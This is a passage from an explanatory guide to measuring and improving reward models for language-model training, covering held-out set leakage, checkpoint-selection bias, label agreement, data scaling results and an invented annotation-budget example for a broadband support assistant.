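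Exact matching misses near-duplicates, such as a maths problem with different numbers. To catch these, a team can group prompts with heavily overlapping wording and put each group entirely in the training set or entirely in the held-out set. If 10% of held-out prompts have a near-duplicate in the training set, and the model is 90% accurate on those instead of 70%, measured accuracy rises by 2 points. That is more than the 1.1 points the summarisation project gained by doubling its data. A larger training set is more likely to contain a near-duplicate of any given held-out prompt, so leakage can make new labels look more useful than they are.

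Public benchmarks carry the same risk, because training data may already include their prompts. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) took about 70% of the prompts for *RewardBench 2* from unreleased conversations between real users and chatbots, and checked for overlap with twenty widely used tests of language models. Without that check, a reward model's benchmark score could appear related to its policy's test results simply because the benchmark and the tests shared prompts.

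### A set drawn only from old policies

New prompts do not help if the responses come from the wrong models. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), Razin, Wang and colleagues trained five reward models on different mixtures of responses. One learned only from responses by the policy they were about to train, and another only from the older responses in UltraFeedback. All the labels came from a separate reward model, ArmoRM, rather than from people.

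The model trained on UltraFeedback was more accurate than the other model on UltraFeedback responses (76.2% compared with 63.0%) but less accurate on the policy's own responses (58.7% compared with 66.0%). A team that tested only on the older UltraFeedback responses would have chosen the wrong model, and a larger test set of those responses would have made the team more confident in its mistake.

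### Choosing the best of many checkpoints

Teams usually train a reward model several times with different settings, save copies (checkpoints) during training, and keep the checkpoint with the highest held-out accuracy. That checkpoint probably scored highest partly because it is good and partly by chance.

Suppose ten independent models all have a true accuracy of 70%. On 500 comparisons, each measured accuracy has a standard error of 2.05 points. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the top scorer's measured accuracy will exceed its true accuracy by an average of 1.54 × 2.05 = 3.2 points. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

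| Equally good models tested | Inflation on 200 comparisons | On 500 | On 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 points | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 7.3 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

Checkpoints from one training run make many of the same mistakes, which reduces how much picking the best one inflates its measured accuracy. If exactly one of any two checkpoints is right on a share D of the n comparisons, the measured accuracy of the best of ten is too high by about 1.54 × √(D/2n). On 500 comparisons, that is 2.2 percentage points when D is 20% and 1.5 when D is 10%.

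Choosing the best checkpoint is still sensible if the models differ in true accuracy. Suppose the true accuracies of ten independent models vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. On 500 comparisons, the winner will score about 3.5 points above the average model, of which 0.7 points are real and 2.8 are luck. The team should use the winner but not report the score that selected it.

The inflation does the most harm when a team compares an old reward model, trained once, with the best of ten models trained on new data. The new data may appear to add 3 points of accuracy when they add none. Testing the same number of models trained on the old and new data removes most of the bias, and a second held-out set, not used to choose the winner, gives a fair estimate of the winner's accuracy.

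Stiennon and colleagues kept such a second set. They tried at least seven learning rates and between three and ten random seeds, and chose the reward model that did best on a development set. They used 1,913 posts for such choices and excluded them from their published evaluations. But a second set gradually loses its value if the team keeps changing the model after seeing the results on it.

### Removing disputed comparisons

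Stiennon and colleagues chose between reward models using only the high-confidence labels, which they expected to match their own judgments 80% of the time.

By the earlier arithmetic, a filter that raises label accuracy from 83% to 90% cuts the comparisons needed to detect a given true gap by about a third. But the filter also discards comparisons, and if it removes more than about a third of them, the test loses more power than it gains.

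It can also change which model wins. Suppose annotators are confident about 600 of 1,000 comparisons and divided on the other 400.

| | 600 clear comparisons | 400 disputed comparisons | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 85% | 55% | 73% |
| Model Y | 82% | 63% | 74% |

On the filtered set, the team would choose X. That does little harm if the disputed responses are nearly equal in quality. But if telling them apart takes skill, Y has learned something valuable that X has not, and accuracy on the filtered set doesn't measure it. Disputed pairs are also common in policy training, where the reward model scores responses that all come from one policy, so accuracy on clear comparisons probably overstates how well the model will do there.

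Giving doubtful comparisons less weight is a milder approach. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tried it on a benchmark of more than 18,000 pairs covering 49 kinds of request. GPT-4 had labeled the pairs, and in a sample its labels matched human judgments on about 75% of helpfulness pairs and 78% of harmlessness pairs. The researchers had two 70-billion-parameter language models judge each pair ten times each, and weighted the pair by the majority's share of the 20 votes.

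Zhou and colleagues found that the weighted scores were no better at predicting which reward models would pick good responses from a set of five. Weighting should have improved the predictions if doubtful labels had been obscuring the differences between models. The researchers suspect that voting made the test easier by favouring pairs that large models can already tell apart. They did not study the question in depth, and their voters were language models, which may share the same errors. Several human labels per comparison could still help, but this experiment gives no reason to assume they would.

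Near-ties can also test whether a reward model gives similar scores to equally good responses, which pairwise accuracy doesn't measure. RewardBench 2 includes 102 questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well on these if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right answers. A team could similarly keep pairs on which experts split evenly and check that the two scores are close.

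### A held-out set in three parts

A random sample, a hard set and a set of the current policy's responses measure different things, so a team should report their results separately. None of their prompts should appear in the training data.

The random part should reflect the requests the policy will receive, with one comparison per prompt and no filter for agreement. Only this part can estimate overall accuracy. It should stay fixed so that successive reward models are tested on the same comparisons. The team should split it in two, using one half to choose checkpoints and the other to measure the accuracy of those chosen.

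A separate hard part of the held-out set is useful because a random sample may contain too few difficult comparisons to show a weakness. It should include pairs that annotators disagreed on in the pilot or that take expertise to judge, with labels from experts or several independent annotators. Mixing these pairs into the random part would distort the estimate of overall accuracy. If a model scores 71% on 700 random comparisons and 58% on 300 hard ones, the combined 67% reflects the 700-to-300 split rather than any real mix of requests.

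The team should select hard pairs by how often human raters disagree on them, not by whether the current reward model gets them wrong. On a set made up only of its mistakes, the current model would score 0%, and almost any replacement would look better, even one that is worse overall.

The on-policy part contains the latest policy's responses to held-out prompts, so the team has to refresh it after each round of policy training. Accuracy may fall from one round to the next because the policy's responses have become more alike, even if the reward model is no worse. The team therefore learns more by comparing the old and new reward models on the same new batch.

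### Does higher accuracy produce a better policy?

Frick and colleagues tested the link with nine reward models and human judges. Each reward model scored 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. The researchers paired the highest-scoring response with a lower-ranked one and used the pairs to train a copy of the language model with DPO. Over six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes between the nine resulting policies and three unaltered models.

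The ratings imply that users would prefer the best policy to the starting model about 55% of the time. Four of the nine policies were rated slightly below the starting model, but the differences were within the margin of error.

Accuracy on PPE's 16,038 human-labelled pairs, leaving out ties, predicted the policies' ranking better than any other measure, with a correlation of 0.77. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with that ranking, and a reward model's ability to rank 20 whole language models correctly barely predicted it. Using accuracy in each reward model's weaker categories instead of its average raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.80. The researchers suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category, so the worst category is worth checking as well as the overall figure.

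With only nine reward models, a rough 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.22 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared 12 metrics across 12 domains, so picking the highest correlation probably inflates it, just as picking the best checkpoint inflates its accuracy. Chatbot Arena users supplied both the benchmark labels and the final votes, so accuracy may predict less well when the annotators and the eventual users are different people.

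Malik and colleagues compared many more reward models but judged the results with standard tests. Most questions in their benchmark have one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. They had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to questions from seven tests, including maths, coding and factual knowledge. The models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses they chose.

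The relationship was much weaker when they trained policies with PPO, using 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Very weak reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark raised the average to about the same level, close to the 60.3 of a comparable policy trained with DPO. For each reward model, they reported the best checkpoint from several settings, which may have narrowed the differences.

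Some reward models with high benchmark scores produced much poorer policies. This happened when the reward model and the policy differed in their later training stages, even if both started from the same Llama base model. It also happened when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues advise teams to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than use the model itself.

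### Why accuracy is not enough

Picking the best of 16 responses and choosing pairs for DPO depend only on how the reward model ranks the responses. PPO also uses the size of the gaps between scores, which accuracy doesn't measure. To show why these gaps matter, Razin and colleagues define reward variance as the variance of the scores a reward model gives to the policy's responses to one prompt. These two invented reward models rank three responses identically.

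| Response | How often the policy writes it | Score from model 1 | Score from model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49.95% | 1 | 1 |
| B | 49.95% | 0 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.1% | −1 | −1 |
| Reward variance | | 0.252 | 0.006 |

Both reward models rank all three responses correctly if people prefer A to B and B to C. But model 2 gives nearly the same score to A and B, the two responses the policy actually writes, so training pushes the policy only weakly from B towards A. Multiplying all the scores by a constant would not fix this if the team then put both models on the same overall scale.

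Razin and colleagues prove that, other things being equal, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the −1/3 power of the variance. The variance under model 2 is 40 times smaller, so its minimum training time is about 3.4 times as long. They also prove, for a simplified kind of policy, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow even when training with an almost entirely inaccurate one is fast.

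They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with each of the five reward models described above and with a sixth that ranked every response exactly as ArmoRM did but with compressed scores. They then measured each policy's gain using ArmoRM. The ranks in the last column follow from the rank correlations they published.

| Share of training prompts with the policy's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Reward variance | Rank by gain after one pass |
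|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.63 | 3 |
| 75% | 73.2% | 65.6% | 0.62 | 2 |
| 50% | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.56 | 1 |
| 25% | 75.4% | 61.6% | 0.44 | 4 |
| 0% | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.31 | 6 |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 100% | 100% | 0.11 | 5 |

Across the six reward models, the gain correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, but at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. A simple average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

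The correlation with on-policy accuracy is negative only because of the compressed model, which the researchers built to illustrate their argument. Among the other five models, the rank correlation with the gain is 0.6 for accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.3 for accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. Five models are too few for precise conclusions, but the result supports testing on the policy's own responses at least as much as looking beyond accuracy.

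Accuracy also matters more as training continues. With the less accurate reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. In a second experiment with four public reward models, training against the one with the highest variance and lowest accuracy raised that model's scores the most, but not the true reward. The best reward model also differed between policies.

### Checking the link for a particular project

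Newer studies suggest that accuracy predicts policy quality only when the test resembles the intended use. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 17 reward models to train policies on multilingual prompts. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results, while accuracy on the paper's own cultural benchmark explained more than 60%.

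*R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons. Their accuracy on one benchmark correlated at only 0.37 with policy performance, compared with 0.95 for a score that also included logical consistency. But all the accuracies were between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range makes a strong correlation hard to find. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also reports that its own benchmark predicts policy quality better than others do. Researchers who propose a benchmark almost inevitably favour the uses it was designed for, so a team should check how well the benchmark predicts its own policy's performance.

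Without training a policy, the team can have the old and new reward models each choose from 16 of the current policy's responses to each held-out prompt, then ask annotators to compare the choices wherever they differ. This won't reveal a problem with score gaps. To check for one, the team can put both models' scores on a common scale, measure reward variance on the same responses, and run a short round of policy training with each model. People preferred Frick and colleagues' best policy to its starting model about 55% of the time. Reliably detecting a preference of that size between the two newly trained policies would take roughly 780 human comparisons.

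## How much does more data add once the checks are passed?

When labels are consistent and cover the right material, adding more usually improves a reward model, but with diminishing returns. Each doubling of the data tends to add about the same small amount of accuracy, which was about 1.1 percentage points in the summarisation project by Stiennon and colleagues. A team with 5,000 comparisons could get such a gain by collecting 5,000 more, while a team with 500,000 would need another 500,000.

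### How large preference datasets are

Published datasets range from a few thousand comparisons to tens of millions, and the largest contain few labels from paid annotators. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, turned votes on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, into 15 million comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a reward model to label 300,000 comparisons. Shen and colleagues report the dataset sizes for Llama 2 and for WebGPT, an OpenAI model that looked up answers on the web.

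| Dataset | Year | Comparisons | Purpose | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 2024 | 7,118 | General requests | People, usually three to five per comparison |
| WebGPT | 2021 | 16,000 | Researched answers to questions | People |
| OpenAI summaries | 2020 | 64,832 | Summaries of Reddit posts | People, mostly one per comparison |
| Aouad and colleagues | 2026 | 300,000 | Measuring the effect of more data | A reward model |
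| Llama 2 | 2023 | 2.9 million | A chat assistant | Mostly people |
| WorldPM | 2025 | 15 million | A starting point for other reward models | Votes by forum users |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 2025 | 26 million | General-purpose reward models | Mostly machines, guided by human-checked labels |

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained a reward model on the smallest set in the table, 6,766 comparisons, and it led RewardBench in October 2024, ahead of more than 140 other models. But they started from a 70-billion-parameter chat model and first trained it to predict ratings of individual responses.

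Its lead did not carry over to harder tests. On the average of seven benchmarks compiled by Liu, Zeng and colleagues, the released version scored 71.6, while their own 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 26 million comparisons, scored 85.8.

### Learning curves

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised validation accuracy by about 1.1 points, compared with about 1.8 for doubling the size of the model.

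Each doubling of the data added about 1.1 points, so growing from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons added about 3.3 points. The first doubling required 8,000 more comparisons, the second 16,000 and the third 32,000. If the trend continued, another 5 points would require 23 times as much data, or about 1.5 million comparisons. Matching the gain from doubling the model's size would require about three times as much data.

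Raising agreement from 72% to 80% makes each label worth about 36% more, which is equivalent to a little under half a doubling of the data. At the same rate, that would add roughly half a point on this curve.

The gain from doubling the data varies between datasets. Shen and colleagues measured it on the four public datasets from their label-flipping experiments. Gains were largest on SafeRLHF, averaging 2.4–4.7% per doubling depending on the model. On all four datasets, the 7-billion-parameter models gained less per doubling than the smaller ones. These gains were on held-out comparisons from the same dataset, and often did not carry over to RewardBench.

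There is no fixed size at which improvement stops. Shen and colleagues note that the accuracy of Llama 2's reward model was still rising at 2.9 million examples.

### How much reward can M comparisons buy?

A reward model's accuracy is only a means to a better policy, so Aouad and colleagues ask how much the policy's true reward can improve when the reward model has learned from M comparisons and the policy can drift at most K from its starting version. K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of drift used earlier.

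Their theory treats training as choosing one response from many. If the quality of responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of 10 random responses is on average 1.54σ above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.51σ above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.24σ above. For large N, the best of N is about σ√(2 ln N) above the mean, so each tenfold increase in the number of responses improves the best one by less than the previous increase did.

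Two things limit how many responses the policy can usefully search.

1. **The labels.** M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. If a share p of them is relevant to a given prompt, the policy knows something about roughly 2pM responses. It has no information about the quality of the rest, so it cannot do better than pick the best of those 2pM.
2. **The permitted drift.** Always choosing the best of N responses moves the policy by a divergence of roughly log N. A policy with a budget of K can therefore search about e^K responses.

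The smaller number decides the outcome, so

gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Without the constants, this is the √(min(log M, K)) law. To show that a policy can come close to the limit, Aouad and colleagues compare every pair within a fixed group of responses. With 300,000 comparisons, they can rank about 775 responses completely. In general, M comparisons are enough to rank about √(2M) responses, and log √(2M) is half of log(2M). For large M and K, the achievable gain is therefore within a factor of about √2 of the limit.

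Noisy labels do not change the shape of the law, but they do require more data. If each response appears in many comparisons, the share it wins becomes a reliable indicator of its quality.

The next table shows how slowly √(log M) grows.

| Comparisons (M) | log M | √(log M) | Increase from ten times as much data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 2.63 | |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 3.03 | 0.41 |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 3.39 | 0.36 |
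| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 3.72 | 0.32 |
| 10,000,000 | 16.1 | 4.01 | 0.30 |

The law also implies that K should grow in step with log(pM), so each doubling of the data supports about 0.69 more divergence. A policy that diverges less than the data support misses some of the possible gain, while one that diverges more risks exploiting errors in the reward model. But a team cannot use the formula to calculate what K should be, because it does not know p, which reflects how well labels on one prompt help with another.

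### Testing the law with a simulated annotator

Aouad and colleagues tested the law using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators, and treated its scores as the true reward. They took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena users, generated 600 responses to each with a 4-billion-parameter language model, and paired the responses into 300 comparisons per prompt. They then trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

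Each reward model scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The researchers used these scores to pick the best of N responses, for many values of N, and recorded the highest average true reward that any N reached. A second method gave high-scoring responses more weight instead of picking one, which approximates the result of reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

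For each combination of model size, label noise and method, the researchers fitted four curves to the results from ten training-set sizes. R² is the share of the variation that a curve explains. Four of the ten combinations are shown here. The first three use best-of-N, and the last uses the weighting method.

| Reward model and labels | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, noiseless | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
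| 0.6 billion, noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion, noiseless | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

Across all ten combinations, the R² for √(log M) ranged from 0.947 to 0.992. The gain still grew roughly logarithmically in the noisy runs, where the simulated annotator chose at random according to the Bradley–Terry model, which changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. By the earlier arithmetic, two such annotators would agree 55% to 66% of the time, less often than people usually do.

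The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M, but it barely separates √(log M) from log M. In the noisy runs with the smallest model, log M fitted slightly better. The difference was statistically significant only for the two larger models with noiseless labels. The two are hard to separate because their curves have almost the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. If they start and end at the same points, they differ by at most about 4% of the total rise. Even at 30 million comparisons, the total gains they predict since 600 would differ by only about 10%.

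The numbers of prompts and weight adjustments also grew with the number of comparisons. The smallest training set contained two prompts and the largest 1,000, so part of the improvement came from wider coverage. The researchers trained for one pass and adjusted the weights once per 600 comparisons, so the smallest set produced one adjustment and the largest 500. More passes over the small sets might have raised the lower end of the curve.

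Finally, the researchers used the true reward to find the best N for each reward model, but a real team would need new human judgements. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and policy training to future work.

### Fifteen million forum votes

*WorldPM* makes a good case for collecting far more data than annotators could label. For each StackExchange question, Wang, Lin and colleagues picked two answers at random and treated the one with more net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) as preferred. They chose StackExchange after training on 800,000 pairs each from StackExchange, Reddit and Quora. StackExchange gave the best results on all five groups of tests, and pairs from its mathematics forum alone did almost as well on general preferences.

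They then trained language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on all 15 million pairs and measured progress by the loss on 12 test sets.

On adversarial tests, where the worse response contains a planted error or is fluent but off-topic, the loss fell steadily for models of every size as the data increased. On objective tests, such as mathematics and code, the 1.5-billion-parameter model did not improve on any. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on some harder ones, while the 72-billion-parameter model improved throughout.

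More data helps partly because the reward model learns to recognize when a shorter answer is better. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of validation pairs in which people preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. Accuracy on the first group then stayed about the same, while accuracy on the second rose with the logarithm of the amount of data. Preferring the longer answer is an easy rule that fits most pairs, and the model needed many exceptions to learn what made the shorter answers better.

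More data brought no lasting improvement at any model size on subjective tests, which used votes by Chatbot Arena users, labels from HelpSteer2's trained annotators, and verdicts by GPT-4. Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest that the reward model learned to give less weight to length and formatting than the judges did. When they adjusted for style, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on most of these tests, but more training data still did not help. The adjustment made little difference on the HelpSteer2 labels, where the loss had also stopped falling, so style cannot be the whole explanation.

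The useful amount of data depended heavily on the test. The researchers had the reward models pick the best of 256 responses, and other language models judged the choices. With the 72-billion-parameter model, results on Alpaca Eval, whose judge tends to favour long answers, peaked at 0.6 million pairs. On Arena Hard, whose judge is instructed to value concision, they improved until about 10 million. Accuracy on the three subjective test sets levelled off at around 3 million.

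### Starting from votes, finishing with labels

A typical project gains more by training on forum votes before its own labels than by replacing its labels with them. Wang, Lin and colleagues trained reward models on three smaller preference datasets, starting from either an ordinary language model or WorldPM. The table gives the style-adjusted accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter models on two parts of PPE.

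| Later training data | Human preferences, without WorldPM | With WorldPM | Mathematics, without WorldPM | With WorldPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs) | 64.8% | 66.7% | 69.9% | 77.2% |
| UltraFeedback (100,000) | 65.1% | 66.9% | 72.8% | 78.2% |
| RLHFlow mixture (800,000) | 68.1% | 68.9% | 79.4% | 83.0% |

WorldPM helped most when the later dataset was small. With it, 7,000 pairs did better on both tests than 100,000 pairs did without it, though still worse than 800,000.

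The columns without WorldPM also give a crude learning curve. Accuracy on human preferences rose by 3.4 points from 7,000 to 800,000 pairs, which is almost seven doublings, or about half a point per doubling. But the datasets differ in much more than size. For example, language models supplied UltraFeedback's labels, although the paper describes all three datasets as human preference data.

### Machine labels guided by people

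Language models can label comparisons far more cheaply than people, but their mistakes tend to follow a pattern. The method behind Skywork-Reward-V2 uses human-checked comparisons to find and correct these mistakes. Liu, Zeng and colleagues started with 40 million public comparisons, many with doubtful labels, from more than 40 sources and processed them in two stages.

In the first stage, people checked one set of comparisons (the gold set) and language models labelled another (the silver set). The researchers repeated these steps eight times:

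1. Train a reward model on the silver set and test it on the gold set.
2. For each gold comparison, find similar unchecked ones. If the reward model gave the correct verdict a probability p of 0.5 or less, take eight. Otherwise take 8 × (1 − p), rounded up.
3. Have several language models label the new comparisons, with similar gold comparisons in the prompt as examples, and combine their verdicts.
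4. Add the machine-labelled comparisons to the silver set and any newly checked human ones to the gold set.

The rule in step 2 directs labelling towards the reward model's weaknesses. For each gold comparison, it adds eight similar comparisons if p = 0.3, three if p = 0.7, and one if p = 0.95.

The second stage was automated. If a comparison's existing label matched the preference of the best reward model so far, the pipeline could keep it. If not, language models judged it, again using gold examples. The researchers also trained a reward model on only the human-checked comparisons and used it as a further filter. This left 26 million comparisons.

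Careful selection mattered more than volume. In an early version of the dataset, which had 16 million comparisons, adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to the starting set brought no improvement. A reward model trained on about 290,000 selected comparisons, 1.8% of the 16 million, beat the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times as large.

The researchers also took comparisons from the 14 million they had discarded, swapped the preferred and rejected responses, and added them to the training data. The average benchmark score rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Reversing labels should help only if most of them were wrong by the benchmarks' standard, but the researchers did not check these labels further and warn that some may be noisy.

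### Do machine labels reduce the need for human ones?

Machine labels reduce the share of comparisons that people have to judge. The first stage produced about one million comparisons, including the machine-labelled ones, so people checked at most about 4% of the final 26 million.

Human judgement supplied most of the improvement in a controlled test of one round. Selecting new data with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human selection raised it by 2.3 points. Giving the language models similar human-checked examples added 0.9 points over language models alone. Liu, Zeng and colleagues say they did not get satisfactory results from fully automatic selection.

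How the annotators worked mattered as much as whether they were human. In another experiment, the same annotators checked three similar sets of comparisons with different amounts of help.

| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting reward model, no new data | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and what to look for | 72.1 | +1.1 |
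| Also search engines, language models and a strict procedure | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Before any checking, reward models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain may not be a real improvement. The 3.2-point gain is much larger than that difference. The procedure required annotators to search the web for factual questions, and they had a language model run code. Annotators could consult language models but had to make the final decision themselves.

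These results support spending more time on each human label and using machines to extend the labels to similar comparisons. They do not show how many human labels a project can save, because Liu, Zeng and colleagues did not compare their method with spending the same money on human labels alone. The researchers also could not afford to use the strongest reasoning models of mid-2025 for large-scale labelling, and newer models may need less guidance.

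A team should keep human labels for testing, whichever model labels the training data. If the same language model labels both the training data and the held-out set, a reward model that has learned the labelling model's preference for long answers will appear accurate.

### Drawing a learning curve

Published rates come from other tasks and models, so a team should measure its own, which it can do with data it already has.

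1. Put the training prompts in random order, keeping all comparisons from each prompt together.
2. Train on the first eighth of the prompts, then the first quarter, the first half and all of them. The subsets are nested, meaning each contains the smaller ones, just as a growing dataset contains its earlier batches.
3. Choose the learning rate and number of passes separately for each size, so that the small subsets are not simply undertrained.
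4. Train several models at each size with different random seeds, and average their accuracies on the same held-out set.
5. Plot accuracy against the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

Repeating the procedure with the prompts in a different order shows how much the curve depends on which prompts came first. The held-out set still has to be large enough to detect small gains, but the total gain over three doublings is easier to detect than the gain from a single doubling.

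Suppose a team with 10,000 comparisons gets the accuracies in the next table. A straight line fitted to them rises by 1.34 points with each doubling of the data. A curve that levels off at 72%, closing about a fifth of the remaining gap with each doubling, fits equally well.

| Training comparisons | Measured accuracy | Straight line | Levelling off at 72% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 64.0% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
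| 2,500 | 65.6% | 65.4% | 65.6% |
| 5,000 | 66.7% | 66.8% | 66.9% |
| 10,000 | 68.1% | 68.1% | 68.0% |
| 20,000 | | 69.5% | 68.8% |
| 40,000 | | 70.8% | 69.5% |
| 1,000,000 | | 77.0% | 71.2% |

The two forecasts differ by 0.6 points for the next doubling, and both suggest a gain of about one point. At a million comparisons, they differ by almost 6 points, and the first four rows don't show which is right. A straight line must eventually fail, because disagreement between annotators limits how high accuracy can go.

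Random error adds to the uncertainty. If each measured accuracy has an independent standard error of 0.8 points, the slope has a margin of error of about ±0.7 points per doubling, so the true gain per doubling could be from 0.6 to 2.0 points. The straight-line forecast has a margin of error of ±1.9 points at 20,000 comparisons and ±2.6 at 40,000.

A team can therefore reasonably forecast one doubling ahead, or two at most, and then redraw the curve with the new data. It can first test the method by leaving out the result from its largest dataset and predicting it from the others. In the example, a line through the first three accuracies predicts 68.1% for 10,000 comparisons, which matches the measured value.

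The forecast also depends on the new comparisons resembling the old ones. Random subsets of Reddit summaries can be used to estimate what more Reddit summaries would add, but not the effect of adding code, hiring experts or labelling a new policy's responses. A flat curve is a reason to recheck agreement and coverage before concluding that the reward model has learned all it can.

During training of the largest WorldPM model, the loss fell smoothly with the logarithm of the amount of data, then dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs. Wang, Lin and colleagues think the model had found a more general way to represent preferences. This happened in a single training run, with more than a thousand times as much data as in the example above, so a team with 10,000 comparisons should not plan on a similar drop.

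## How would a team spend 20,000 labels?

The project and results in this section are invented. A broadband company wants a reward model to train an assistant that answers customers' messages. It can pay for 20,000 labels and divides them as follows.

| Purpose | Comparisons | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| First pilot, three labels each | 300 | 900 |
| Second pilot, three labels each | 300 | 900 |
| Held-out set, 400 comparisons labelled twice | 2,000 | 2,400 |
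| Training, one label each | 15,800 | 15,800 |

The team measures agreement first, because changing the instructions later would cast doubt on every label bought under the old ones, including the held-out labels. It then builds the held-out set so it can measure the effect of the first training labels. It plans coverage before buying training data and revises the plan after each purchase, because it can't know what the trained policy will write.

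### Two pilots

First, four support managers compare a few dozen pairs of replies themselves, discuss their disagreements and draft instructions. Stiennon and colleagues began the same way, working with a few hired annotators.

In the first pilot, annotators agree 61% of the time (about ±4 points). That is just above the level at which low agreement alone would justify a pause, but trying to raise it with a second pilot would take only 900 labels. Without that pilot, the team would have 16,700 training labels, worth about 3,700 perfectly consistent ones by the earlier multiplier. Running it would leave 15,800 labels, which would be worth more than the 16,700 if agreement rose by even one point.

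The team looks for the cause by sorting the comparisons into types of request. Annotators agree 71% of the time when company policy allows what the customer wants, but only 51% when it doesn't, such as when a customer asks for a refund after the deadline. On these requests, two annotators often each call a different reply "much better", so near-ties are not the main problem. Two managers who separately label 100 of the same comparisons agree 78% of the time, so the company does have a standard, but the instructions didn't make it clear. Some annotators had chosen whichever reply would please the customer, even if it promised a refund the company would never pay.

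Under the new instructions, a reply loses if it promises something the policy forbids. If both replies follow the policy, annotators should choose the one that solves the problem sooner, and consider tone only to break a tie. The annotation page now shows the relevant policy.

The same annotators then label 300 new comparisons and agree 73% of the time, a rise of 12 points, give or take about 5. The remaining 15,800 labels are equivalent to about 7,300 consistent ones, roughly twice as many as before. Annotators agree with the managers on 74% of a sample, close to the 75% expected if both groups apply the same standard. If the annotators had agreed with each other but not with the managers, the team would have gone back to the instructions.

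### How realistic is the improvement?

Published projects report gains of similar size, though most changed more than the instructions. The clearest case is *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), a test of how well models judge answers about images. In its pilots, some annotators objected to details that the image could not settle, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. After the researchers told annotators to concentrate on major errors and omissions, the share of answers on which all three annotators agreed about correctness rose from 61% to 75%. This is equivalent to a rise from 74% to 83% in agreement between pairs of annotators.

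In *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions*, Stureborg, Chen and colleagues (2024) report figures very close to the invented ones. Their annotators chose which of two replies to a worry about vaccines was better tailored to the reader's opinions, and agreement rose from 57.3% in the first round to 73.2% in the second. But for the second round they invited back only the most accurate 8% of annotators, paid them more and used stronger language models to write the replies. Better instructions alone might have raised agreement much less.

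*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that weighted kappa on helpfulness, a measure of agreement between annotators, rose from 0.465 to 0.706. The researchers clarified how the guidelines applied to unusual cases, but they also filtered out outlying ratings, as in HelpSteer2-Preference, and removed annotators who often disagreed with others. The final dataset left out about half of all annotations. If the support team had to discard half its training labels, it would lose one doubling of its data.

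The closest real project is Airbnb's. In *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 40 support agents chose between two suggested replies while they served customers. Reviewers found the agent's choice consistent with what the agent told the customer in 83.2% of cases, compared with 63.5% for an earlier process that used spreadsheets. The difference suggests that people label more carefully when the choice is part of their work. These figures are not comparable with the pilot's 73%, which measured a different kind of agreement.

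### What the held-out set can detect

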